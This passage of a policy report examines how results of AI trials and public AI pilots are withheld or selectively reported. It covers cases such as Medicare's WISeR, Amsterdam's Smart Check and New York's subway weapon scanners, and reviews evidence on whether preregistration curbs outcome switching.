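A figure from medicine in general gives a middle estimate. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives*, a 2026 study of what leading medical journals publish, cites research in which trials with statistically positive results were 2.69 times as likely to be published as others. If the same ratio held for AI trials, correcting for it would reduce the 40 favourable trials in Ceccarelli's review to about 15 (40 ÷ 2.69), against 14 unfavourable ones, and the success rate would fall from 74 per cent to about half. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI trials, so this is only an illustration, though the fall resembles the one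 from 94 to 51 per cent in the antidepressant files.

AI trials might also succeed often for reasons other than selective reporting, so the true success rate may well be high. Hospitals seldom run a randomised trial unless the software has already done well on stored cases. Many of the trials also had a fairly easy test to pass. In 46 of the 86 trials that Han's group found, the main outcome was about diagnosis, such as how many growths a doctor spotted during a colonoscopy with software marking the screen. Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that several of their positive trials measured intermediate steps or patient engagement rather than health. The total also depends heavily on a few products, because four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials in Han's set.

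### Trials that public money paid for

None of these cohorts gives a reporting rate for publicly funded AI trials. Registries record a lead sponsor, but a university or hospital sponsor may pay for its trial with a government grant, a charity's donation or its own budget. Maru's 18 government-led studies are therefore only some of the publicly funded ones. Wang and colleagues found that US federal agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, had helped to pay for 11 per cent of the interventional AI trials and 5 per cent of the observational studies, or roughly 128 of 1,725 in total. Of all 451 completed studies in that survey, regardless of funder, 427 had posted no results.

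He and colleagues come closest to showing how often publicly funded trials report results. Trials led by a medical or academic institution without commercial money made up 61 per cent of the registered trials but only about half of those with any results, so they seem to have reported less often than the rest. This group mixes government grants with charitable and university funds, and it may include more trials that were still running. The finding is still some evidence against the idea that secrecy is mainly a problem with commercial sponsors.

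The other 2026 cohort is of little help here. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, started from FDA-authorised products and looked for the trials behind them. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had a journal article. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials. The method relies on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would miss a trial that a public hospital ran after the product was on sale.

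The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows that public hospitals can run such trials and report them in full. It tested AI in the national breast screening programme, with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and state funds for clinical research. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had their X-rays read in the standard way, by two radiologists. For the other half, software marked suspicious areas and scored each X-ray for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

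The researchers registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and defined three analyses in its protocol. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses each in turn. The interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not fallen. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported how the screening had performed and what kinds of cancer it had found.

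A sponsor with a product to sell could have stopped reporting once the trial had found extra cancers at screening. Some of those may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, and these take up to two years to appear. The final report, published in early 2026, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The uncertainty range runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The result met the trial's preset standard for being no worse, but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

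MASAI is not typical. The median AI study in Rokach's list has 193 participants. A hospital that tries out a triage tool on one ward does not have the staff to write three papers or a journal ready to publish them, but it could still post a page of summary results.

Several researchers want the reporting of AI trial results to be compulsory. A paper by He and colleagues recommends extending the principles of the 2007 US law to AI trials, with registration in advance and mandatory reporting of outcomes and adverse events. Li, Zhang and Zong (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, found hardly any neutral or negative studies in their field and support mandatory publication of every AI trial registered in advance. Maru and colleagues ask only that sponsors post summary results even where no law requires it, and point out that a registry will accept findings that no journal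 would print.

Li's version would leave out unregistered trials, which would give sponsors a reason not to register. He and colleagues avoid this by making registration compulsory as well, but they describe continuing confusion about which AI studies count as trials. Some journals have dealt with this confusion by requiring registration for any study that collects new data on people to see whether an intervention works, however an ethics board classifies it. A law with the same test would cover many of the hospital projects that are now treated as quality improvement.

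## Case reports of public AI pilots whose results were withheld, obtained or published

Most of what the public knows about AI pilots in welfare, policing and insurance comes from individual cases. These usually come to light because a journalist filed a records request, a campaign group sued or an official chose to publish. Case reports can show what an agency withheld, how hard it was to obtain and what outsiders learned from it. But they leave out pilots that never came to light, so they cannot show what share of pilots go unreported or whether agencies hide bad results more often than good ones.

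### Two British welfare tools

In November 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) presented three tools as examples of how AI could help its staff. One, A-cubed, was meant to give work coaches in jobcentres quick advice on moving people closer to employment. Another, Aigent, summarised the evidence in claims for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, for use in decision letters. Both were publicly funded departmental projects.

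Two months later the public learned that DWP had dropped both. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) followed up a Guardian report that had used freedom of information requests to find at least half a dozen abandoned AI prototypes. Neither Toth's article nor the government's reply to it gives an error rate, the number of claimants involved or a reason for stopping. Readers therefore can't tell whether Aigent left out evidence that mattered to a disabled person's claim, or worked well but cost too much.

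A government spokesperson answered that proof of concept projects are "deliberately short", that the government does not expect all of them to become long-term, and that "the learning from them can be used in the future". Most of this is fair, since a department that tries many tools and keeps few may be spending its money sensibly. But a council or foreign benefit agency thinking of buying similar software cannot use the lessons without access to them.

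DWP kept the third tool, Whitemail, which scans letters from claimants to pick out vulnerable people who need help quickly. DWP does not tell claimants about the tool, which makes it hard for them to ask how well it works. According to DWP's internal data protection assessment, they "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative".

### The tools Britain closed in 2026

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, announced the next British closures in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had closed four pilots. Redbox helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings, and Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debate. Caddy was a chatbot for advisers at Citizens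 Advice, a charity that helps people with problems such as debt and benefits. Medguard supported pharmacists. The government had launched all four in January 2025 as part of a publicly funded suite called Humphrey.

Only Caddy and Medguard come close to a high-stakes domain. A bad Redbox summary of a policy paper mostly wastes an official's time. A disclosure rule for high-stakes trials might therefore have covered only half of the closures.

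Murray wrote that the pilots "successfully showed how AI can improve workplace efficiency" and that newer, widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. The department's specialists would move to projects with more effect on the public. Murray gave the same verdict on four different tools, and efficiency is a strange measure for Medguard, since a hospital would first want to know whether pharmacists who used it made fewer mistakes.

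Murray also promised to share the findings through the government's AI Knowledge Hub. As quoted by Global Government Forum, the promise has no date and does not mention readers outside government, so it is unclear whether the public will be able to see them. Posting them in the UK Evaluation Registry, the government's database of its own evaluations, would remove the doubt. The Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation of its own Redbox trial almost five months after the news of the closures, too late for anyone arguing for or against the decision in May.

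### WISeR in American Medicare

CMS has published far more about WISeR's design than the British departments published about their pilots, but its disclosures about the model's results fall far short of what Congress and campaigners have requested.

Before WISeR, traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval of treatments, known as prior authorisation. The trial covers patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and steroid injections for back pain. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for his injection. In February the clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had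 to come back about a month later. Doctors may treat patients without requesting approval, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, which can take weeks or months.

CMS pays a vendor for each refused request that never leads to a paid claim. It takes the average regional payment for that treatment over the previous year, subtracts the share of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors used to refuse, and gives the vendor a percentage of the rest, up to 20 per cent according to EFF's complaint. If the average payment were $5,000 and the old refusal rate 3 per cent, a vendor on the top rate would earn 5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $970 per refusal. A successful appeal would cancel the payment. Low quality scores cut a vendor's pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to a reporting guide that EFF obtained, so poor work would cost the vendor at most $97 of the $970 unless CMS withheld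 payment or ended the agreement.

The law gave CMS ten days to decide whether to speed up EFF's January request and twenty working days to answer it. CMS acknowledged the request on 14 February but had released nothing when EFF sued on 25 March. The first batch of records came out on 8 September. On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages.

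Members of Congress also had trouble getting results. In June, 31 House Democrats wrote that CMS had "not yet released comprehensive data" and asked for denial rates, appeal outcomes and when CMS would share its first audit, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the notice launching the trial was a rule, which the health department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had called the notice guidance and told some members about it informally.

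The records cover roughly the first three months of the trial, when two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS expects within 72 hours. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors. In February the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and the Arizona vendor, Zyter, had not sent any letters. Both blamed start-up problems that they said they had mostly or wholly fixed. CMS had also questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials.

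About a month before launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. If it did so, Ohio's earliest approval figures contain no information about AI. But doctors in Ohio complained in March of waiting more than six weeks for an answer, so the stopgap evidently did not work smoothly. A summary table of approvals by state would not show the vendor's notice or these delays.

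In Texas, the vendor approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Private Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92 per cent of requests, at least in part, in 2024. Critics cite the gap as a sign of excessive refusals, but the comparison is weak because CMS picked the WISeR treatments for being prone to misuse, so a well-run review should refuse more of them. The CMS official in charge of such models said he expected some variation early on. The gap between 62 and 84 per cent is more informative, since it suggests that software alone would have refused many requests that a doctor thought justified, although some requests may have passed the second time because the clinic sent a missing document.

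There is less evidence about the effects on patients. Doctors described people crying in pain while they waited. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not establish that anyone went without necessary care.

EFF had asked for tests of accuracy, bias and hallucination (false statements that an AI system makes up). Its list of the roughly 1,800 pages released after a lawsuit includes contracts, status reports, feedback forms and companies' applications, but no such tests. Outsiders therefore still know very little about WISeR's AI, though they know a good deal about how the program is managed.

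CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the Medicare trial as a way to protect patients from unnecessary and sometimes harmful procedures. The trial excludes emergencies and services where delay would pose a substantial risk, and CMS can remove vendors that make many inaccurate decisions.

CMS also plans an independent, federally funded evaluation, which it will use to decide whether WISeR qualifies for expansion. The design is good. According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS chose states it could compare with others in the same claims-processing region. The possible outcomes listed in CMS's request for applications are also sensible, and include emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. But these are only examples of what CMS "may assess", so the evaluators could choose their main outcomes after seeing the data.

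The document sets no publication date. CMS has published such evaluations before, and the Federal Register (2025) notice for WISeR cites the final report on an earlier trial of prior authorisation for ambulance trips. The statute behind WISeR also requires CMS to publish evaluation results in a timely way, but sets no fixed deadline. CMS will therefore probably publish the evaluation, but it is unclear whether it will do so before adding services or states, which it may do in later years.

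### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a publicly funded system that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so being wrongly flagged is a burden on applicants.

Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, reconstructed how the system developed. The system scored each application on 15 items of data and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

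The city first ran the system on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Judged by the city's chosen measure, the share of each group that the system wrongly flagged, people without Dutch citizenship fared about 30 per cent worse than citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be victims of a wrong flag as Westerners. Lighthouse Reports sets out the original model's figures on several measures:

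| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch applicants because the groups differ in the share of applicants with nothing to investigate. Dividing the second row by the third gives that share, which is about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. With such a difference, a fix that narrows the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The difference may itself come from prejudice, because caseworkers supplied the labels. An agency that could choose its measure after seeing the results could call the same system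 biased against either group, or fair.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight among the cases worth investigating and less among the others, and did the reverse for non-Western applicants. On the old applications, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center.

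The city then used the corrected system on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real investigations. The bias returned in a different form, with Smart Check now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. Part of the problem was a threshold set too low for real applicants. The city could have adjusted it, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Because Smart Check had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city no longer had a comparison group for its bias figures. In late November 2023 it announced that it would shelve the system.

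The public learned all this because Amsterdam was unusually cooperative. Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data early in 2023, before the live pilot, and the city complied at once. Similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year. European privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers. It returned counts of right and wrong decisions for eight demographic splits, at each stage and for both versions of the model. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Even so, it let outsiders find a problem the city had not tried to correct. The system was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than everyone else, and the reweighting had widened that gap.

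The official record would have given readers the opposite impression. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page marks Smart Check as out of use. Two years after the pilot, the page still listed the tool's advantages, including more equal treatment and better judgement than staff, but gave no pilot results. It also gives different dates for the pilot, April to July. Officials evidently wrote the text in advance and later updated only the status.

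### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In late July 2024 the New York Police Department (NYPD) began testing AI-powered weapon scanners on subway passengers. Fortune (2024) had reported that March that the maker, Evolv, was accused of doctoring software test results to make its scanners look better. The test ran for 30 days at 20 stations, and passengers could refuse the scan and enter through another turnstile. An Evolv investor said the trial cost city taxpayers nothing. If so, the scanners were on free loan, though the city still supplied the officers.

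Mayor Eric Adams, who had promised to release the results of the subway weapons scanner pilot, called it "very impressive" in late August without giving any figures. Newspapers pressed for the data for months before the NYPD issued a four-sentence statement one night in October. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or ordinary pocket knives.

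The NYPD reported a false alarm rate of 4.29 per cent, or 118 of 2,749 scans. In an essay published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, the rate was 90 per cent, because 118 of the 130 alarms were false. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the nuisance to passengers and the second how likely an officer is to be responding to a false alarm. Adams had talked of fitting every turnstile with a detector. At the police rate, 3 million daily riders would set off about 129,000 false alarms a day.

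The statement lacks the most important figure, the number of weapons the scanners missed, which the trial could not measure because nobody searched the people they let through. The investor nevertheless claimed that no guns had got past. Sommerfeldt, in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, quotes a researcher from the surveillance research group IPVM, who suspected that the police had set the scanners to a low sensitivity, which would reduce false alarms but let more weapons through. Finding no guns means little anyway, because people carrying one could use another entrance. The statement also omitted the number of refusals, the time each scan took and the number of officers needed.

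The Legal Aid Society called the test "objectively a failure", while the investor congratulated Evolv on the same figures. Neither Adams nor the police would say what they had set out to learn. If the NYPD had registered a target before the first scan, such as a minimum number of illegal weapons found per thousand passengers, the dispute would have been much easier to settle.

### What each release let outsiders learn

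| Pilot | How the public learned | What came out | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-cubed and Aigent | Information requests | The fact that DWP had dropped them | Any results, and the reasons |
| UK closures of 2026 | Minister's letter | A general claim of efficiency | Figures for each tool |
| WISeR | Lawsuit | Delays, refusals, complaints, pay terms | Accuracy and bias tests, patient outcomes |
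| Smart Check | Records request and cooperation | Right and wrong decisions by group | Individual records, an outside check of the counts |
| New York scanners | Police statement | Scans, alarms, weapons found | Missed weapons, refusals, staffing |

A disclosure's content matters more than its length. Four sentences from the NYPD were enough for outsiders to recalculate the false alarm rate, and Amsterdam's counts let them test definitions of fairness that the city had not chosen. The WISeR records are many times longer, but outsiders cannot use them to do either analysis for the AI. They are better at showing how a trial went wrong in practice, which summary results would probably hide. For example, they show that one vendor had planned to approve everything, which a buyer of prior authorisation software would want to know.

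Smart Check also weakens the claim that privacy law prevents disclosure in welfare cases, because the city released useful results without releasing anyone's file. It is not evidence against the objection about trade secrets, since Amsterdam had no vendor's product to protect. Trade secrets were central to the long court fight over iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded test of lie-detection software for border control.

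The cases are also a skewed sample of agencies. Amsterdam could open its files quickly because it had measured bias carefully and was willing to defend its record. Agencies that took no such measurements have no comparable results to release, even if the law requires disclosure. Rotterdam, which also used an algorithm to score welfare recipients, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code that would have checked whether its model singled out vulnerable groups.

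## Comparisons of trials before and after compulsory registration

Registration may not change what people report. If the New York police had registered a target for their weapon scanners, they could still have reported something else. There seems to be no study of whether registration changes reporting in AI trials. The evidence comes from medicine, economics and psychology, and none of it comes from an experiment that required some trials to register and exempted others.

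Registration might matter because some good results arise by chance. Suppose an AI tool has no effect and a pilot measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 per cent. With twenty outcomes it is 40 per cent. A sponsor that picks its main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report success fairly often with a useless product, compared with 2.5 per cent of the time if it names the outcome beforehand and keeps to it.

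### Publicly funded heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared the results of 55 large heart disease trials published before and after ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all the trials, each of which tested a drug or dietary supplement and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered before publication, 2 (8 per cent) did.

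This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin examined the main alternative explanations.

| Rival explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared the drug with an active treatment, which is harder to beat than a placebo | 60 per cent of the earlier trials used a placebo, and 64 per cent of the later ones |
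| Companies had less influence later | Companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured good results |
| Early failures went unpublished | Trials this large nearly always reach a journal |
| The later drugs were less promising | Researchers had already studied nearly all of them, and the FDA had approved them |
| Ordinary care improved, leaving less for a new drug to add | Possible |
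| The institute took more part in running the trials | Nearly 80 per cent of the later trials had its direct involvement, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones |

Unpublished failures cannot account for much of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no main paper for 10 of the 84 trials they searched for. Even if all 10 were early trials that showed no benefit, the early success rate would fall only to 17 in 40, or 43 per cent. The last two explanations are harder to dismiss. If most patients already take effective drugs, a new drug has fewer heart attacks to prevent.

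The lists of trials also show a change in main outcomes. About half of the earlier trials measured something such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most of the later ones counted heart attacks, strokes or deaths, which are harder to reduce. This change doesn't explain the drop either, because among trials that counted such events, roughly 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

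The best evidence that registration played a part is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that result as the main one, the success rate might have stayed near its old level. Before 2000 they were often free to do so, and 7 of the 30 articles did not name a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin, however, counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the registry existed, including two in 1991. Most of these teams had probably chosen their main outcome and begun collecting data long before they registered. Registering that late can still discourage teams from switching outcomes if nobody has seen the results, but it isn't registration in advance. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot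 show that registration caused the change.

### Drug makers testing their own drugs

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pair of drugs that had different funders, because companies tend to test better drugs and pick weaker competitors, which makes a simple comparison of company trials with other trials misleading. The drug maker Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

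Oostrom compared sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pairs of treatments, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had paid for the trial or had ties to one of the researchers. On a standardised scale, a drug did 0.17 better when it was sponsored, about half the average gap of 0.35 between a drug and the placebo or weakest drug in its trial. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in size, length and dose. Most of the advantage seems to have come from companies leaving unfavourable trials unpublished.

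The advantage shrank from 0.22 in trials published up to 2005, when the leading medical journals began to require registration, to 0.07 in later ones. Oostrom also compared registered with unregistered trials and found an advantage of 0.19 without registration and none with it. This second result is less certain, because only 12 per cent of the trials in the sample were registered and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

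Matching the drugs removes one source of confounding but doesn't separate the effect of registration from other changes over time. Congress passed its law on reporting results in 2007, and the sponsors' advantage kept falling afterwards. Norms about openness were changing too. The overall advantage was smaller when Oostrom left out trials from before 1991, so it may have been shrinking before registration was compulsory. The registered trials also came about ten years later than the unregistered ones, so comparing the two groups is partly a comparison of earlier and later trials.

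Registration alone did not get results published. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but the sample included results for only 23 per cent of them. Kush Dhody, the president of a contract research company, told Drug Discovery News that the study's findings may not apply beyond psychiatric drugs and that it does not capture all the unpublished trials. Psychiatrists score these drugs by judging patients' behaviour, which leaves more room for bias than a blood test does. Many AI pilots depend on similar judgements, such as staff ratings of how useful a summary was.

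Two other studies of medical trials looked for a pile-up of results just past the threshold for significance, a sign that researchers have adjusted their analyses to reach it. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found a pile-up among unregistered drug trials that had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov. But an unpublished 2015 study, cited by Brodeur and colleagues in the work described next, compared results in medical journals before and after the registration rules and found no change around the threshold. These tests would miss a researcher who swaps a failed outcome for one with a very strong result.

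### Registration with and without a detailed plan

The registry of the American Economic Association requires only a few basic facts about a trial. Researchers choose whether to attach an analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how, and about half do. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compares trials registered with and without a plan. It draws on 15,992 test statistics from all 314 articles on randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before the trials ended, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

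One method estimates how much more likely a journal is to publish a significant result than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |
| Registered, with no discussion of the sample size needed | 1.77 |
| Registered, with such a discussion | 1.38 |

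Registration alone made no difference. Brodeur and colleagues also compared the number of results just above and just below the 5 per cent significance threshold, and again found no difference for registration alone. Among registered trials, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a pre-analysis plan, but there was no such gap at the looser 10 per cent threshold.

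This is a cross-sectional comparison of different trials from the same period, so it does not establish that plans work and registration alone doesn't. The researchers running the trials chose whether to register and whether to write a plan, and careful people may do both. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the researchers' institutions and the journal, among other things, but could not adjust for carefulness. The groups are also small, and the team calls the analysis of plans exploratory because it was not in their own registered plan.

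Brodeur and colleagues also report in a footnote that, on the threshold test, trials with a plan did better than trials registered without one, but no better than unregistered trials. The unusual group may therefore be the people who registered without a plan, some of whom perhaps wanted the credit for registering without being constrained by a plan. Brodeur and colleagues leave that question to future research.

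They also warn that the link might not hold if registration were compulsory. Researchers who volunteer a detailed plan mean to follow it, but an official who must upload one to release a grant may copy the one from the last project. This matters for AI trials because the proposed scheme would be compulsory.

Even the existing registrations were often vague. A researcher might register "health outcomes" rather than something specific, such as the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the published estimates from registered trials were for unregistered outcomes, and eight of the 83 articles reported no registered outcome. Vague entries matched 74 per cent of the published estimates, compared with 68 per cent for specific entries, because almost anything counts as a health outcome. Scoring sponsors by how well their reports match their registrations would therefore reward vague registrations.

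Brodeur and colleagues did not find that trials with specific registry entries had fewer results just past the 5 per cent significance threshold, and found only a hint of this at the 10 per cent threshold. The case for detailed entries rests more on what they let a checker see than on evidence that they change behaviour.

### Publication promised before the results

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement, the registered report. Before the study begins, reviewers judge the question and the method and the journal decides whether to publish, so the result cannot affect the decision. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

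The figure of 96 per cent is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of confirming it, the success rate would be only 80 per cent. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are often too small to detect the effects they look for.

The 52-point gap still doesn't measure the effect of registration, because this is another cross-sectional comparison. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they think are unlikely to hold, or for repeating findings they doubt, since a promise of publication is most useful when the result is likely to disappoint. Either habit would lower the success rate of registered reports even if ordinary papers were unbiased. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap.

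The format also combines an outside check of the plan with a promise to publish, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. A public funder could do both by having someone review the plan before it releases the money and then posting the results on its own website, which would be easier than persuading a journal to publish them.

### Outcome switching after registration

In most of medicine, nobody compares the published article with the outcomes its sponsor registered. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had made that comparison. In the median study, 31 per cent of trials had a main outcome that differed between the registry and the article. Among the studies that checked outcomes registered in advance, the median was 41 per cent. The higher figure makes sense, because a team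 that registers late can copy the outcome from its finished article so that the two match.

These figures are rough, because discrepancy rates in the 27 studies ranged from zero to 100 per cent (the highest from a single trial) and Jones and colleagues rated only five studies as having a low risk of bias. They also cannot be used to establish cause, since there is no unregistered group to compare with, and a switch cannot be detected without a registered outcome. Eight studies examined whether the changes favoured significant findings. In the median study, half of the changes did, though the researchers often could not tell. Of the nine studies that looked at funding, eight found that industry trials were no more or less likely than others to have discrepancies, and one found that they had fewer. This is a reason to check universities and public bodies as well as companies.

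Newer checks show that the problem persists. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, examined trials published in 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases from 2017 to 2021. Of the 285 trials whose pre-specified and reported main outcomes they could compare, 76 (27 per cent) had changed the outcome. In 32 of these, the change was to the time at which researchers measured it. Of 282 trials in journals that require registration, 41 were unregistered.

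Registries accept incomplete entries. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, followed 67 trials from their first registry entry and found that details of outcomes and timing were often missing at the start. Sponsors filled in many of them later, but an outsider can't be sure that an outcome added later was chosen before the data came in. The researchers did not try to separate honest amendments from selective ones.

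Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare any change of outcome. The team found 58 misreported trials and sent the journal a correction letter for each. According to Shang and colleagues, trials had added an average of 5.3 new outcomes without declaring them. Some additions will have been trivial, and adding an outcome does not necessarily mean that a bad one was hidden.

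The letters met resistance. One reply quoted in *COMPare* granted that pre-specification matters but said "it is not an altar at which to worship". Another said that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong". Both points are true, and CONSORT allows for changes to planned outcomes, but the letters objected that the researchers hadn't declared them. EASE's *How deep does the misreporting rabbit-hole go?* (2019), a comment from the European science editors' association, suggests that if the richest journals misreport this often, those with fewer resources may do much worse. An AI pilot in a benefit office usually has no journal, so probably nobody will compare its planned and reported outcomes unless the funder or a regulator does.

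### How specific an AI trial's plan must be

Sponsors of AI pilots have unusually many outcomes to choose from. Software can easily log processing times, error rates, staff overrides and user ratings, and split each by site, month and type of case. With so many figures, some will look good by chance, and a registered aim such as "improve efficiency" does not rule any of them out.

Brodeur and colleagues describe a sensible standard in which a plan specifies a small number of outcomes in enough detail for an independent researcher to reproduce the measurement. Two analysts working separately from the same plan and data should arrive at the same main figure.

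The results for the New York scanners and Amsterdam's welfare model depended on which formula people used, so entries such as "the false alarm rate" or "equal treatment" would have been too vague. The plan has to specify the denominator for any rate and, for fairness, the groups and the measure.

It also has to fix the date of measurement, the detail that most often changed in Shang's trials. Staff may distrust a new tool in its first week and accept its advice without checking by the sixth month, so an agency that could choose the date afterwards could pick the one with the most favourable result. For a tool that flags benefit claims, an adequate entry might read: "We will measure the share of claims flagged with the tool between 1 March and 31 August in which investigators find nothing wrong, and compare it with the share among claims that staff flag without the tool. Success means that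 the tool's share is at least five percentage points lower." The entry should also give the number of claims the office expects to handle and explain why that number is enough.

A plan this exact will sometimes turn out to be wrong, because a vendor may replace the model halfway through or too few staff may use it. Agencies should be able to amend the plan, provided they date and explain each change and keep the old version visible. The World Health Organization already requires the registries it approves to keep a history of changes. The economists' registry also offers an embargo, which hides the details of a trial until a set date. A police force could use one to commit to its plan in advance without telling suspects about the trial while it runs.

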